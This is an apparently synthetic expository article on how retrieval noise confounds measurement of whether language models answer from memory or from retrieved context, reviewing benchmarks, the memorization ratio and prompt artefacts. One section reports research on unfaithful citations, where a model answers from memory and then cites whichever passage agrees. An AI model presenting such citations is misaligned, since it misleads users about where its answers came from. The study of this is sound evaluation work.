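# Retrieval noise as a confounder in measuring how much a language model relies on supplied context

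## Answers from memory and answers from retrieved text

A language model can answer a factual question from what it learned in training or from text supplied with the question. Many question-answering systems combine the two. A search program retrieves passages that seem relevant, and the model answers with those passages in its input. To find out how much each source contributes, researchers usually compare the model's accuracy with and without the passages. But search programs also return passages that are off topic, misleading or contradictory, and this retrieval noise changes answers by itself. It is therefore a confounder, a factor that varies along with the thing being tested and also affects the outcome.

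### What a model stores

A language model is a program that computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. Developers run it over vast amounts of text and adjust its parameters, or weights, usually billions of them, until it predicts the next token well. Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues call the result a base model in *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy* (2024). Further training on sample instructions and human preferences turns it into an instruct model, the kind most people use.

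Predicting text well takes facts as well as grammar. A model that gives "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is" has in effect stored that fact. Parametric knowledge, or memory, is what a model can answer from its weights without supplied text. This knowledge has gaps. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, about 14,000 questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure. With no passages to read, it got 35% right, and only 19% on the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects. Memory also stops growing when training ends. A model cannot answer from its weights about a client's files or yesterday's news, as Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in the review *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*.

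### The retrieval pipeline

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a language model information that its weights lack. Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced the term in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They called the weights parametric memory and the searchable collection of documents non-parametric memory. The basic form of RAG used today has five steps.

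1. Before any question arrives, an engineer cuts the documents into passages. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. An encoder, itself a neural network, turns each passage *d* into a list of numbers, a vector, such that texts on similar matters tend to get similar vectors.
2. A user asks a question *q*, and an encoder turns that into a vector as well.
3. The retriever scores the passages by multiplying the two vectors together, sim(*q*, *d*) = **q** · **d**, and returns the *k* passages with the highest scores, the top-*k*. Experimenters often set *k* somewhere between 1 and 10. An older retriever called BM25 scores by shared words instead.
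4. A program joins an instruction *I*, the retrieved passages *C* and the question *Q* into one text, the prompt. Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, write this as *P* = [*I* ‖ *C* ‖ *Q*].
5. The model continues the prompt token by token, and the continuation is the answer.

It is hard to trace an answer to its source because, in the last step, the model computes each token from its weights and the whole prompt together. It doesn't switch between the two sources, and the finished answer doesn't show where it came from. In newer agent systems, the model itself chooses whether to search, what to search for and how often, but it still produces the answer in the same way.

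### What comes back, and how to score it

A gold passage is one that annotators marked as containing the evidence for the correct answer. An unmarked passage may still contain the answer, and Mazuryk and colleagues keep a separate class for retrieved passages that contain the answer string. Random passages come from the corpus without regard to the question. A distracting passage ranks high because its topic is similar to the question's, but it does not contain the answer.

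A retrieved passage can mislead a model even when it contains the answer. Cuconasu and colleagues give the example of the question of who played the Penguin in the television series *Batman*. The answer is Burgess Meredith. One retrieved passage was about an animated film and named Paul Williams, who usually voiced the character in cartoons, but it did not contain the answer. Another did contain it, but was mainly about the film *Batman Returns* and named Danny DeVito first. The base version of Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, answered Meredith, while the chat version answered DeVito.

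A conflicting passage supports a different answer from the model's own or from another passage's. Evaluators often construct such passages deliberately. *Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems* (2026) used software to replace the true answer in passages with a fabricated name. Retrieval noise covers random, distracting and conflicting passages. Label errors, such as labeling a passage "distracting" when it contains the answer, cause separate problems.

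A question is a hit if the retrieved set contains the annotated evidence, and a miss otherwise. Retrieval recall is the share of questions that are hits, but definitions vary. Mallen and colleagues count a hit when the answer string appears in the single top passage, regardless of annotation. *Quantifying Memorization and Retriever Performance in Retrieval-Augmented Vision-Language Models* (Carragher, Jha and colleagues, 2025) uses "recall" for the share of retrieved sources that are correct, which is normally called precision. Recall matters a good deal under any of these definitions. For GPT-3 with one passage per question, Mallen and colleagues measured an overall recall of 0.42. Recall was 0.88 on the 17% of questions where retrieval corrected a wrong answer, and 0.14 on the 10% where it made a correct answer wrong.

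Software usually marks the answers. Under strict exact match, an answer is right only if it equals a reference answer, ignoring differences in capitals, punctuation and articles. Many studies are looser and accept any output that contains a reference answer. Even then, "Roosevelt" fails if the reference is "President Roosevelt", as Mazuryk and colleagues note. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, checked outputs by hand and found errors in both directions. "Goalie" failed against "goaltender", and "rugby union" passed because it contains "rugby". The second error matters more here because "rugby union" was the outdated answer the test was meant to catch, so the scorer counted a use of the old text as a use of the new.

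### Four test conditions

Evaluators try to tell whether a model answers from memory or from retrieved text by asking it the same questions with different text in the prompt. In the closed-book condition, the prompt contains no passages. In the retrieved condition, it contains whatever the retriever returned, relevant or not. The oracle condition uses exactly the gold passages, and the random-passage condition uses only passages unrelated to the question.

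Closed-book and oracle scores often serve as a floor and a ceiling. On questions that need two documents, the best of the eight models in *CORTEX* (2026), GPT-5.4, scored 47.2% closed-book and 96.1% with the gold documents. *L-RAG* (2026) points out that no deployed system can run the oracle condition, because it requires knowing in advance which paragraph has the answer. The oracle score is also not a strict upper limit, because models sometimes score higher with retrieved passages. In *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, Xia (2026) scored answers from 0 to 1 by their word overlap with the reference. On one set of synthetic questions, Qwen2.5-14B reached 0.903 with the oracle passages and 0.975 with retrieved ones. Xia attributes such cases to gaps in the annotated evidence, which can leave out a neighbouring sentence or an alternative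 name that retrieved text happens to include.

The closed-book floor also has a weakness, because removing the passages changes the length of the prompt and usually its instruction. Replacing them with random passages removes only the evidence and keeps the length and instruction roughly the same. Carragher and colleagues used a worst-case retriever for this purpose in their work on models that answer questions about images. It picked at random among sources labelled as distractors, so a labelling error could reintroduce the evidence.

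### One question, four prompts

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) ran three of the four conditions on Llama 3.1 8B, another small Meta model. One question, about the American football quarterback Colin Kaepernick, was "What team did Kaepernick play for?" The expected answer was the San Francisco 49ers. Prompts that contained passages also instructed the model to answer only from them, or to reply "Not enough information" if it couldn't.

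| Condition | Result | Where a correct answer could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | "San Francisco 49ers" | Memory, or a guess |
| Retrieved | "Not enough information" | Memory, the text, or both |
| Oracle | Not run | Memory, the text, or both |
| Random passages | No answer given | Memory, or a guess |

In the closed-book test, the model had no text to copy from, so its answer, the 49ers, came from its weights. It is unlikely to have guessed the team, though Mallen and colleagues found that some kinds of question can be guessed, since a person's name often indicates their nationality. When the retriever then supplied three passages that lacked the evidence, the model no longer gave the correct answer. Its weights had not changed, but an evaluator who saw only the result with retrieval might wrongly conclude that the model did not know the team.

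If Fasolino had added the oracle condition, with a passage stating that Kaepernick played for the 49ers, the model would very probably have answered correctly. But nobody could have told whether the answer came from memory or from the passage, because both gave the same team. With a passage naming a different team, the answer would have shown which source the model used.

Over all questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 83.7% closed-book, 77.6% with retrieved passages and 0% with irrelevant ones, where it declined to answer all 147 times. The zero reflects an instruction that ruled out memory, so it doesn't measure how much the model remembers. The closed-book prompt told the model to use its own knowledge, so the two prompts differ in their instructions as well as their passages. The 147 runs also cover only 37 distinct questions, mostly about famous subjects. Without an instruction that rules out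 memory, a model can answer from it even when retrieval fails. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the system of Lewis and colleagues was right 11.8% of the time when no retrieved document contained the answer.

### Evidence and noise arrive together

Retrieval adds both evidence and noise, and the accuracy gain (accuracy with retrieval minus closed-book accuracy) measures only their net effect. In *Know Before You Fetch*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) gave Qwen3-8B about 2,000 trivia questions, first alone and then with five passages from a Wikipedia index. Accuracy rose only from 54.1% to 55.5%, because the passages turned 14.7% of the questions from wrong to right and 13.2% from right to wrong. Dong and colleagues then drew the five passages from a small pool of documents that came with each question and usually contained the answer. Accuracy reached 84.1%, with 33.7% of the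 questions going from wrong to right and 3.7% from right to wrong. The gain was 1.4 points with the first set of passages and 30 with the second, although the questions and the model's memory were the same.

### Why anyone wants the number

People ask how far a model relies on its context for different reasons, and they mean different things by it. Someone who pays for a search index wants to know how much it improves the answers. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) describes a design for a web whose publishers control what AI systems receive. Its answering model got 67% of one benchmark right with nothing retrieved, against 86% for the full pipeline. The paper concluded that retrieval was adding comparatively little, which follows only if the passages spoiled few of the answers that the model would have got right without them. Someone worried about tampering wants to know how easily false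 context can turn a right answer wrong. When Fasolino planted false statements in all three retrieved passages, 72% of the answers that had been right became wrong.

The most common practical reason to distinguish answers from memory and answers from retrieved text is that a company has corrected a document and wants to know whether the answers will change. Lewis and colleagues had an encouraging result in 2020. They asked their system who held each of 82 political offices that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018, using a Wikipedia index from one year or the other. The system named about 70% of the leaders correctly when the index matched the year in question and 12% or fewer when it didn't, so the answers largely followed the documents.

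In later work, however, models did not always answer from new information. When researchers altered the facts in tests of *KARLA* (2026), a system that looks facts up in a knowledge base, the model sometimes still gave its memorised answer. *STALE* (2026) studied agents that keep notes between sessions. The new information was among the retrieved notes in 67.8% to 77.5% of cases, depending on the type of question, but it did not reliably determine the answers.

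Poikarayil and colleagues isolated the effect most cleanly. They used invented histories of numbered statements in which a later statement replaces an earlier one. In one, *The Marriage of Figaro* is first attributed to Pierre Beaumarchais and then to Thomas Kyd. Each prompt held four statements. Given the new statement and three unrelated ones, Qwen2.5-7B answered all 74 questions correctly. Swapping one unrelated statement for the old one reduced accuracy to 44.6%, and in every new error the model gave the outdated answer. The newer Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 100% to 87.8%.

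Beaumarchais did write the play in the real world, and many of the other outdated answers were also true. The old answer was therefore supported by the prompt and, very likely, by the models' weights. Memory alone was not enough to produce it, since both models answered "Kyd" when the old statement was absent. The experiment doesn't show whether that statement would have had as large an effect with an unfamiliar play, where memory could not contribute. Poikarayil and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with unfamiliar names.

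## What it means to rely on context

Researchers who write that a model "relies on" its context may mean any of four things:

- **Benefit:** the model answers more accurately with the context than without it.
- **Dependence:** the model would answer differently if the context were different.
- **Support:** the context entails the answer.
- **Preference:** the answer follows the context, or memory, when the two disagree.

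A model can rely on a passage in one of these senses and not in the others.

### Benefit and dependence

Both notions compare two answers to the same question. Let A(*q*, *C*) be the model's answer to question *q* with context *C*, and let *s* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For two contexts *C* and *C′*:

benefit = *s*(A(*q*, *C*)) − *s*(A(*q*, *C′*))

dependence = 1 if A(*q*, *C*) ≠ A(*q*, *C′*), otherwise 0

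If *C′* is empty, the average benefit over a set of questions is the accuracy gain from supplying the context. Context can't help or harm without dependence, because identical answers get the same score. But a model can depend on context without benefiting from it, as when it swaps one wrong answer for another. Averaging hides more of the dependence because gains and losses cancel. In the trivia test by Dong and colleagues, for example, more than a quarter of the answers changed but accuracy barely rose.

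Benefit can also be negative. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) describes a pilot with 200 questions in which all four models scored lower with passages from every retriever than with no passages. Qwen2.5-3B got 19.5% of the questions right by exact match with no passages, 12.0% with passages from a vector search and 5.5% with passages from BM25.

A test of dependence has to hold everything except the context fixed. If the software picks tokens partly at random, two runs of the same prompt can differ. The evaluator also needs to know what happens without the edit. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, copied four words from a model's answer into a retrieved passage and checked whether the model then cited that passage. In one version, they chose passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Because of this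 choice, the citation rate was 100% with no words added. With the words added, it was 79% to 90%, so the edit lowered the rate. An evaluator without the 100% baseline could mistake the second result for a large increase caused by the copied words.

### Support and preference

Support is a relation between a text and an answer, so a reader can check it without running the model. A text can contain the right answer without supporting it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) use the question "What is the capital of Germany?" A document saying that Berlin has the best nightlife mentions Berlin but doesn't show that it is the capital.

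Some passages support an answer only when combined with what the model already knows. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls such context complementary. Suppose someone asks for the capital of the country where Picasso was born, and the passage says only that he was born in Spain. Whether it supports "Madrid" depends on whether the evaluator lets the reader use the knowledge that Madrid is the capital of Spain. A strict evaluator would count the answer as correct but unsupported, and some measures attribute such answers to the model's memory.

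A model's preference between context and memory applies only when it has an answer in memory and the context points to a different one. This preference also varies with the task. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a keynote lecture, reports that models tended to follow the context when checking claims, where conflicts were common, and more often used memory for common-sense questions, where conflicts were fewer.

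### Four hard cases

The table applies the four notions to cases where they give different results. In the first three rows, the model knows the right answer, and the baseline is its closed-book answer. In the last row, the baseline is a prompt that contains only the gold passage.

| Case | Benefit | Dependence | Support | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and passage both give the right answer | 0 | 0 | Yes | Does not apply |
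| A passage leads the model to a wrong answer | −1 | 1 | Only if the passage states that answer | Context, if the passage states that answer |
| An irrelevant passage triggers a refusal | −1 | 1 | No answer to support | Neither source |
| Extra passages help only by changing the form of the output | +1 | 1 | None from the extra passages | Does not apply |

In the first case, a model that knows the capital of Germany reads "The capital of Germany is Berlin" and answers "Berlin". It gives the same answer without the passage. If an evaluator changes "Berlin" to "Munich" in the passage, the model may well answer "Munich". The answer therefore depends on the passage when the evaluator edits it but not when the evaluator removes it, and both results are correct. As with Kaepernick's team, either the passage or the model's memory could have produced the original answer.

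A citation doesn't show whether an answer came from the cited document or from the model's memory. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and helped cause it. A model could answer from memory and then cite whichever passage agrees, and the output would look the same. They found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful in this way. Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on a smaller model, adding the four copied words to passages it had not cited. The citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of statements on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 3% on a set based on web pages. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker but switched its citation from his biography to the plot summary of a *Batman* television episode. These results show that citations can follow matching words, but not where the answers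 came from.

The second case covers two kinds of error. In one, the context supports the wrong answer and the model follows it over its memory, as when a passage says that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917 and the model repeats this. In the other, the context does not support the wrong answer. The Llama 2 chat model named Danny DeVito as the Penguin, but its passage did not say that he was in the television series, so there was no conflict between the context and the model's memory.

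Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the third case in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, using questions that Qwen2.5-7B could usually answer from memory. The model refused none of these questions when given no passages, but refused 35.5% of them when given ten passages that lacked the answer. When one of the ten passages contained the evidence, it again refused none. The unhelpful passages came from a search, so they resembled the questions in topic. The model's memory was the same throughout, and the unhelpful passages contained no usable answer that could have replaced the remembered one.

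The fourth case comes from Mazuryk and colleagues, who gave Llama 3 8B the gold passage and measured an accuracy of 14.6%. Adding 12 random passages, which contained no evidence, raised accuracy to 68.7%. With the gold passage alone, the model had often printed blanks and part of the instructions instead of an answer. The researchers then put the prompt in the model's chat format, allowed longer outputs and removed a five-token limit from the instruction. After these changes, accuracy was 87.0% with the gold passage alone and 85.4% with the random passages added. The earlier benefit was real by the definition above, but it did not come from information in the random passages.

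### The memorization ratio

The best-known measure of preference is the memorization ratio. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions that a model had answered correctly with a passage. They replaced every mention of the answer in the passage with another name, date or number, and asked again. They then counted how often the model gave the original answer, the substitute or something else. In the notation of *Parameters vs. Context* (2025), the ratio is

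MR = ParR / (ParR + ConR)

ParR is the share of answers that match the model's memory, and ConR is the share that match the altered context. Among answers that match either source, a ratio of 0 means that all of them match the context, and a ratio of 1 means that all of them match memory.

Answers that match neither source are in neither term, so they have no effect on the ratio. Results from *Parameters vs. Context* show how much this can hide:

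| Model and questions | ConR | ParR | MR | Matched neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | 43.3% | 43.8% | 50.2% | At least 12.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, MQuAKE (questions about edited facts) | 18.7% | 17.9% | 48.9% | At least 63.4% |

The two models have almost the same ratio, but the first usually gave an answer from one of the two sources, while the second usually gave an answer from neither. The last column is a minimum because one output can match both sources. For Mistral 7B on Natural Questions, the two shares total 104.8%, so at least 4.8% of its outputs were counted twice.

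Retrieval noise can therefore change the ratio without any change in the use of memory. Suppose that on 100 questions a model gives 30 answers from memory, 60 from the altered passage and 10 others. The ratio is 30/90, or 33%. If distracting passages then spoil half of the 60, the model still gives 30 answers from memory, but the ratio rises to 30/60, or 50%. The model seems to rely more on memory, although it has only become worse at reading. If the noise spoiled half of the answers from each source, the ratio would stay at 33% and wouldn't show the damage.

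Longpre and colleagues read 40 of the leftover answers and found that 8 were one of the two expected answers in a different form, such as "Amsterdam" for "New Amsterdam". Another 12 were other text from the passage, so the model had used the context but the scoring did not count it. In 19 cases the model had made up an answer that was not in the passage. Strict scoring therefore excludes some answers that belong in the ratio, along with others that don't.

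The choice of questions is also a problem, because a model that answers correctly with the original passage may never have known the answer without it. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) notes that the ratio cannot separate different behaviours on such questions, since the model may have no memorised answer to return to. The ratio also depends on the retriever. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) describes models that read many passages at once, and reports that they relied more on memory when fewer answers could be found in the retrieved evidence.

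### Separate scores for separate contexts

Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025) built *CUB*, a benchmark that tests how language models use gold and irrelevant contexts as well as conflicting ones. Each test item comes with one of these three types of context. The items come from CounterFact, which has simple sentences to complete; Natural Questions; and DRUID, which has claims to check against web evidence. They tested nine models, from GPT-2 XL to Cohere's 111-billion-parameter Command A, and seven techniques meant to make models use context more, less or more selectively.

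What counts as good use depends on the context. With a gold or conflicting context, the model scores 1 if its answer is the one that the context promotes. With an irrelevant context, it scores 1 if it repeats its own closed-book answer, even if that answer is wrong. So the score for conflicting contexts measures preference, and the score for irrelevant ones measures freedom from dependence. The gold score is harder to interpret, since a model that knows the fact can get full marks without reading. (The similar term "context utilization" in *SCORE* (2026) means something else, namely how far the model's confidence falls when a claim is taken out of the context.)

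These are some of the results without any special technique, in percent:

| Model and dataset | Gold | Conflicting | Irrelevant | Average | Accuracy with conflicting context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B instruct, Natural Questions | 76.2 | 65.0 | 31.0 | 57.4 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B instruct, Natural Questions | 81.4 | 59.9 | 43.8 | 61.7 | 28.6 |
| Command A, Natural Questions | 79.2 | 62.7 | 28.9 | 56.9 | 12.3 |
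| Qwen2.5 32B instruct, CounterFact | 99.4 | 4.9 | 92.6 | 65.6 | 81.0 |
| Command A, CounterFact | 100.0 | 100.0 | 4.1 | 68.0 | 0.0 |

The last two models have similar averages on CounterFact, but Command A adopted every false statement and almost never kept its own answer when the context was irrelevant, while Qwen2.5 32B did nearly the opposite. Command A scored 100 for conflicting contexts, but its accuracy there was 0 because the context always promoted a false answer.

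These figures depended heavily on the prompt. On CounterFact, Hagström and colleagues at first gave Command A only the text to complete, with no instructions. With a better prompt, its score for irrelevant contexts rose from 4.1 to 48.4. It reached 99.9 when the model first judged in a separate step whether the context was relevant. Such techniques usually lowered scores for other types of context. On Natural Questions, the same separate check raised Qwen2.5 7B's score for irrelevant contexts from 31.0 to 73.3 but lowered its gold score from 76.2 to 66.1 and its conflicting score from 65.0 to 52.2. None of the seven techniques worked well for all three types of context.

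Labelling partly explains the low scores for irrelevant contexts on Natural Questions. The irrelevant passage was the most relevant-looking unmarked paragraph from the same Wikipedia page as the gold passage, so it was usually distracting rather than random. Hagström and colleagues found that in 14% of cases at least five of the nine models switched to the correct answer after reading it. Some of these passages probably contained the evidence, and a model lost a point for using it. Others gave a hint without supporting the answer, such as one that consisted of the heading "Scythe" for a question about the grim reaper's weapon. DRUID provides little evidence about irrelevant contexts, as only 0.4% of its test items, about 17, had one.

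### How instructions change the right answer

CUB counts following a relevant context as correct. Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024) defend the same rule in *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* because the world changes and a model's knowledge goes out of date. That is a good reason to trust a corrected company document, but not a passage that someone has tampered with. Users can settle this by telling the model which source to put first.

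Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Adapt to Varying User Needs?*, tested three such instructions. "Context-exclusive" allows only the documents and requires "I don't know" if they don't help. "Context-first" allows memory when the documents are irrelevant. "Memory-first" allows the documents only when the model is unsure. For a model that knows the capital of Germany, the correct responses would be:

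| Instruction | Passage says Berlin | Passage says Munich | Irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-exclusive | Berlin | Munich | I don't know |
| Context-first | Berlin | Munich | Berlin |
| Memory-first | Berlin | Berlin | Berlin |

"Berlin" is the true answer in all nine cells but the wrong response in three. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) scores models by the strictest instruction, so when the context lacks the answer, a model must refuse rather than answer from memory to pass.

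Whether a model is wrong to answer from memory also depends on its instructions. In *Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems*, GPT-4o-mini kept its own answer in 47.1% of cases where that answer conflicted with the supplied text. This violated the prompt, which told it to answer strictly from the text, but would have been correct if the prompt had told it to prefer its memory.

Wu and colleagues tested two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen2.5 models on three datasets. By their strictest measure, a model passes a question only if it responds correctly in all nine cells. No model reached 50%, and Llama 3.1 8B scored close to zero in some cases. But even a model that had an independent 90% chance of being right in each cell would pass only 39% of the questions.

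The scores for single cells are more informative. When the passage agreed with memory, switching to the context-exclusive instruction lowered accuracy on HotpotQA, whose questions need two documents, by up to 12.1 points for Qwen2.5 7B and 4.1 for Llama 3.1 8B. The models often failed to use the answer in the prompt. Wu and colleagues sampled questions that a model got wrong only under this instruction, and found that 52% to 98% of the errors were "I don't know", depending on the model and dataset. When the passage contradicted memory, the same switch raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models by nearly 20 points and lowered that of Llama 3.1 models by up to 10.2 points.

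## How irrelevant passages change answers

Irrelevant passages can change a model's score in four ways, even if none of them contradicts the right answer. The model may take a wrong answer from a passage that looks relevant. It may refuse to answer because the passages lack the evidence. It may do worse simply because the prompt is longer. Or it may give the right answer in a different form, which the scoring software may reject.

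The best-known experiment mixed these effects together. In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) gave small models a gold passage along with distracting or random ones. Their example of a distracting passage describes the colour of Joséphine's horse when the question is about Napoleon's. Distracting passages lowered accuracy, but random passages could raise it by up to 35%. If this were true of language models in general, people who build retrieval systems would benefit from adding random text to their prompts.

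The models were prompted to extract an answer of at most five tokens from the documents, or to reply "NO-RES" if no document contained one. The software stopped each output after 15 tokens and stored the models' weights in a compressed 4-bit form to save memory. An output counted as correct if it contained a reference answer. In 2026, Mazuryk and colleagues repeated the experiment with these restrictions and then with looser ones.

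### Wrong answers from look-alike passages

Distracting passages also lowered accuracy when the experiment was repeated. Llama 2 7B answered 56.5% of questions correctly with the gold passage right before the question. Adding one distracting passage cut this to 42.8%, and adding ten cut it to 37.1%. With the gold passage in the middle of 18 distracting ones, accuracy was 18.0%.

A distracting passage's resemblance to the question explains only part of the loss in accuracy. One random passage in the same position cut Llama 2's accuracy to 48.8%, so the model might have lost about 8 of the 14 points it lost to a distracting passage if any other passage had been there instead.

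Distracting passages also differ a good deal among themselves. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how distracting a single passage is. They gave a model one question *q* and one irrelevant passage *p*, and told it to answer from the passage or to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage didn't contain an answer. The distracting effect is the probability that the model does not refuse:

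DE(*q*, *p*) = 1 − *P*(NO-RESPONSE | *q*, *p*)

A score of 0 means the model is certain to refuse, and 1 means it is certain to answer something. The software can read this probability without generating an answer. Before scoring, Amiraz and colleagues used another model to remove passages that contained or implied the correct answer, so that refusing was always the right response.

The score counts any answer as a distraction, even a correct one from memory. If a model ignores the instruction and answers a famous question anyway, every passage for that question could get a high score. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use the score mainly to rank passages for the same question. The rankings were similar across models, so a passage that distracted one model usually distracted the others.

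Irrelevant passages near the top of the search results had a higher distracting effect on average than those further down. Adding a reranker, a second model that puts the results in a better order, raised the average in the top positions further. This makes sense because an irrelevant passage reaches the top only by looking relevant, and whatever makes it look relevant to the search software may also mislead the model that reads the results. An evaluator who installs a better retriever therefore turns more questions into hits, but also makes the remaining irrelevant passages more misleading.

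Amiraz and colleagues tested whether the score predicted real errors by pairing each irrelevant passage with the gold passage and asking models questions from Natural Questions. They called a passage weak if its distracting effect was below 0.2 and hard if it was above 0.8. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of the seven models, averaged over both orders of the two passages.

| Model | Gold passage only | With a weak passage | With a hard passage |
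|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1 | 80.1 | 75.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6 | 80.1 | 73.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82.4 | 80.4 | 73.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6 | 79.4 | 71.5 |

Across all seven models, a hard passage lowered scores by 6 to 11 points and a weak one by 0.5 to 5.4. The largest model's scores fell the least.

In one of their examples, the question was which film has the song "On the Road Again", and the gold passage named *Honeysuckle Rose*. A second passage, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the experiment, said that many people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon 3 3B, a small model, then answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. It picked a film title that appeared near the right words, although trusting the passage would have ruled that film out. The passage's distracting effect was 1.00 for this model, 0.31 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.04 for Llama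 3.3 70B.

Claude wrote four kinds of passage for these tests. Each passage gave a wrong answer as a possibility, denied a wrong answer, described a hypothetical case, or only shared the question's topic. On average, passages that gave a wrong answer as a possibility distracted models most, and those that only shared the topic distracted them least. A shared topic may therefore do little harm unless the passage also contains something that could be mistaken for an answer.

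### Random passages and broken outputs

Mazuryk and colleagues also reproduced the gains from random passages, although the gains were uneven. With the gold passage nearest the question, 14 random passages raised Llama 2's accuracy from 56.5% to 58.7%, and six raised that of MPT 7B, another early model, from 18.1% to 26.8%. When the gold passage came first, random passages lowered Llama 2's accuracy, to 34.7% with 18 of them. The gain was larger in a more realistic test, in which the prompt held search results rather than a guaranteed gold passage. Adding 15 random passages to four from BM25 raised Llama 2's accuracy from 20.6% to 29.5%.

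Three of the four newer models, Mistral 7B, Falcon 3 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, showed no such gain under the original prompt. All three did best with the gold passage alone, and Qwen2.5 fell from 59.6% to 52.3% with 14 random passages added. The exception was Llama 3 8B, which rose from 14.6% to 68.7%, as described in the previous section.

Without the random passages, 73.6% of Llama 3's outputs contained placeholder text, and 98.5% of those outputs were wrong. For a question about the number of death row inmates in the United States, the gold passage contained the answer, 2,718, but the output was a row of blanks, a note that the answer came from the document, and the words "Please extract". Adding random passages made such outputs rarer, though Mazuryk and colleagues don't establish why.

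They then loosened the restrictions in three steps. The table shows accuracy in percent for Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, this time with uncompressed weights. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Settings | Llama 2, gold only | Llama 2, 14 random added | Llama 3, gold only | Llama 3, 14 random added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, 15 tokens | 60.9 | 61.0 | 14.6 | 67.9 |
| Chat format | 9.1 | 22.9 | 67.5 | 35.2 |
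| Outputs of up to 100 tokens | 54.7 | 68.9 | 77.7 | 80.8 |
| No five-token limit, no "NO-RES" option | 81.3 | 78.9 | 87.0 | 85.1 |

The apparent effect of 14 random passages on Llama 3 changed from a gain of 53 points to a loss of 32, then a gain of 3 and finally a loss of 2, even though the passages and the model's knowledge were the same in every row.

The chat format stopped Llama 3 from printing placeholders, but it led both models to begin with an introduction. When asked where the surname Mora comes from, one model began "The answer can be found in Document" and reached the 15-token limit before giving the answer, "Spanish". The limit cut off 46.0% of Llama 3's wrong outputs with the gold passage alone and 73.6% with the random passages, which made noise seem very harmful. Raising the limit to 100 tokens removed most of this problem. Llama 2 still wrote "NO-RES" in 51.7% of its wrong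 outputs when the prompt contained only the gold passage. Some of these outputs also attempted an answer, such as "Dr. Tara Knowles (NO-RES)" when the question asked for the actress who played her.

The repaired prompt also raised accuracy overall. With it, all five models in this test scored between 81% and 87% when given only the gold passage. Adding random passages changed these scores by less than 3 points.

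Mazuryk and colleagues also tried a second prompt that asked for a short answer and allowed "Unsure about answer". With this prompt, adding 14 random passages still raised Qwen2.5's accuracy, from 76.1% to 78.4%, but lowered Llama 2's from 77.3% to 72.3%. The direction of the effect can therefore still depend on the model and the prompt, but the effect is much smaller than it appeared from Llama 3's broken outputs.

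The role of the compressed weights is less clear. Mazuryk and colleagues conclude that compression did not cause the original gains. Their MPT results support this, since the uncompressed model's accuracy still rose from 17.5% to 28.1% with six random passages. Their figures for uncompressed Llama 2 are inconsistent. Its accuracy started at 60.9%, and with 14 random passages it is 61.0% in one table and 53.6% in another, so neither table shows a real gain.

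Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also reported, in *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp*, that noise can help. They used multiple-choice questions, which leave less room for a badly formed answer, and placed meaningless strings such as "history transform cover managed that hand black" next to the gold passage. On one dataset, adding these strings raised the average accuracy of eight models from 72.2% to 79.7%.

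Most of that gain came from one model, Llama 2 13B, which rose from 29.3% to 72.3%. The other seven rose by an average of only 2.4 points. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. A model that scores 29.3% when given the evidence has probably failed for some reason other than the difficulty of the passage, much like Llama 3 with its placeholders.

The other seven models all improved, by 0.7 to 3.7 points, so their gain is harder to dismiss. Wu and colleagues suggest that noise leads to clearer reasoning and more regular answers. They compared 100 pairs of outputs from each dataset by hand. On average, the reasoning was clearer with the noise in 37 pairs and clearer without it in 31. This difference is small and doesn't show why meaningless text should help.

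### Loss from length alone

Every added passage makes the prompt longer. If length itself does harm, a model can lose accuracy even when nothing in the added text misleads it. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to isolate this effect. ("Retrieval" here means finding the evidence within the prompt, not searching a collection of documents.)

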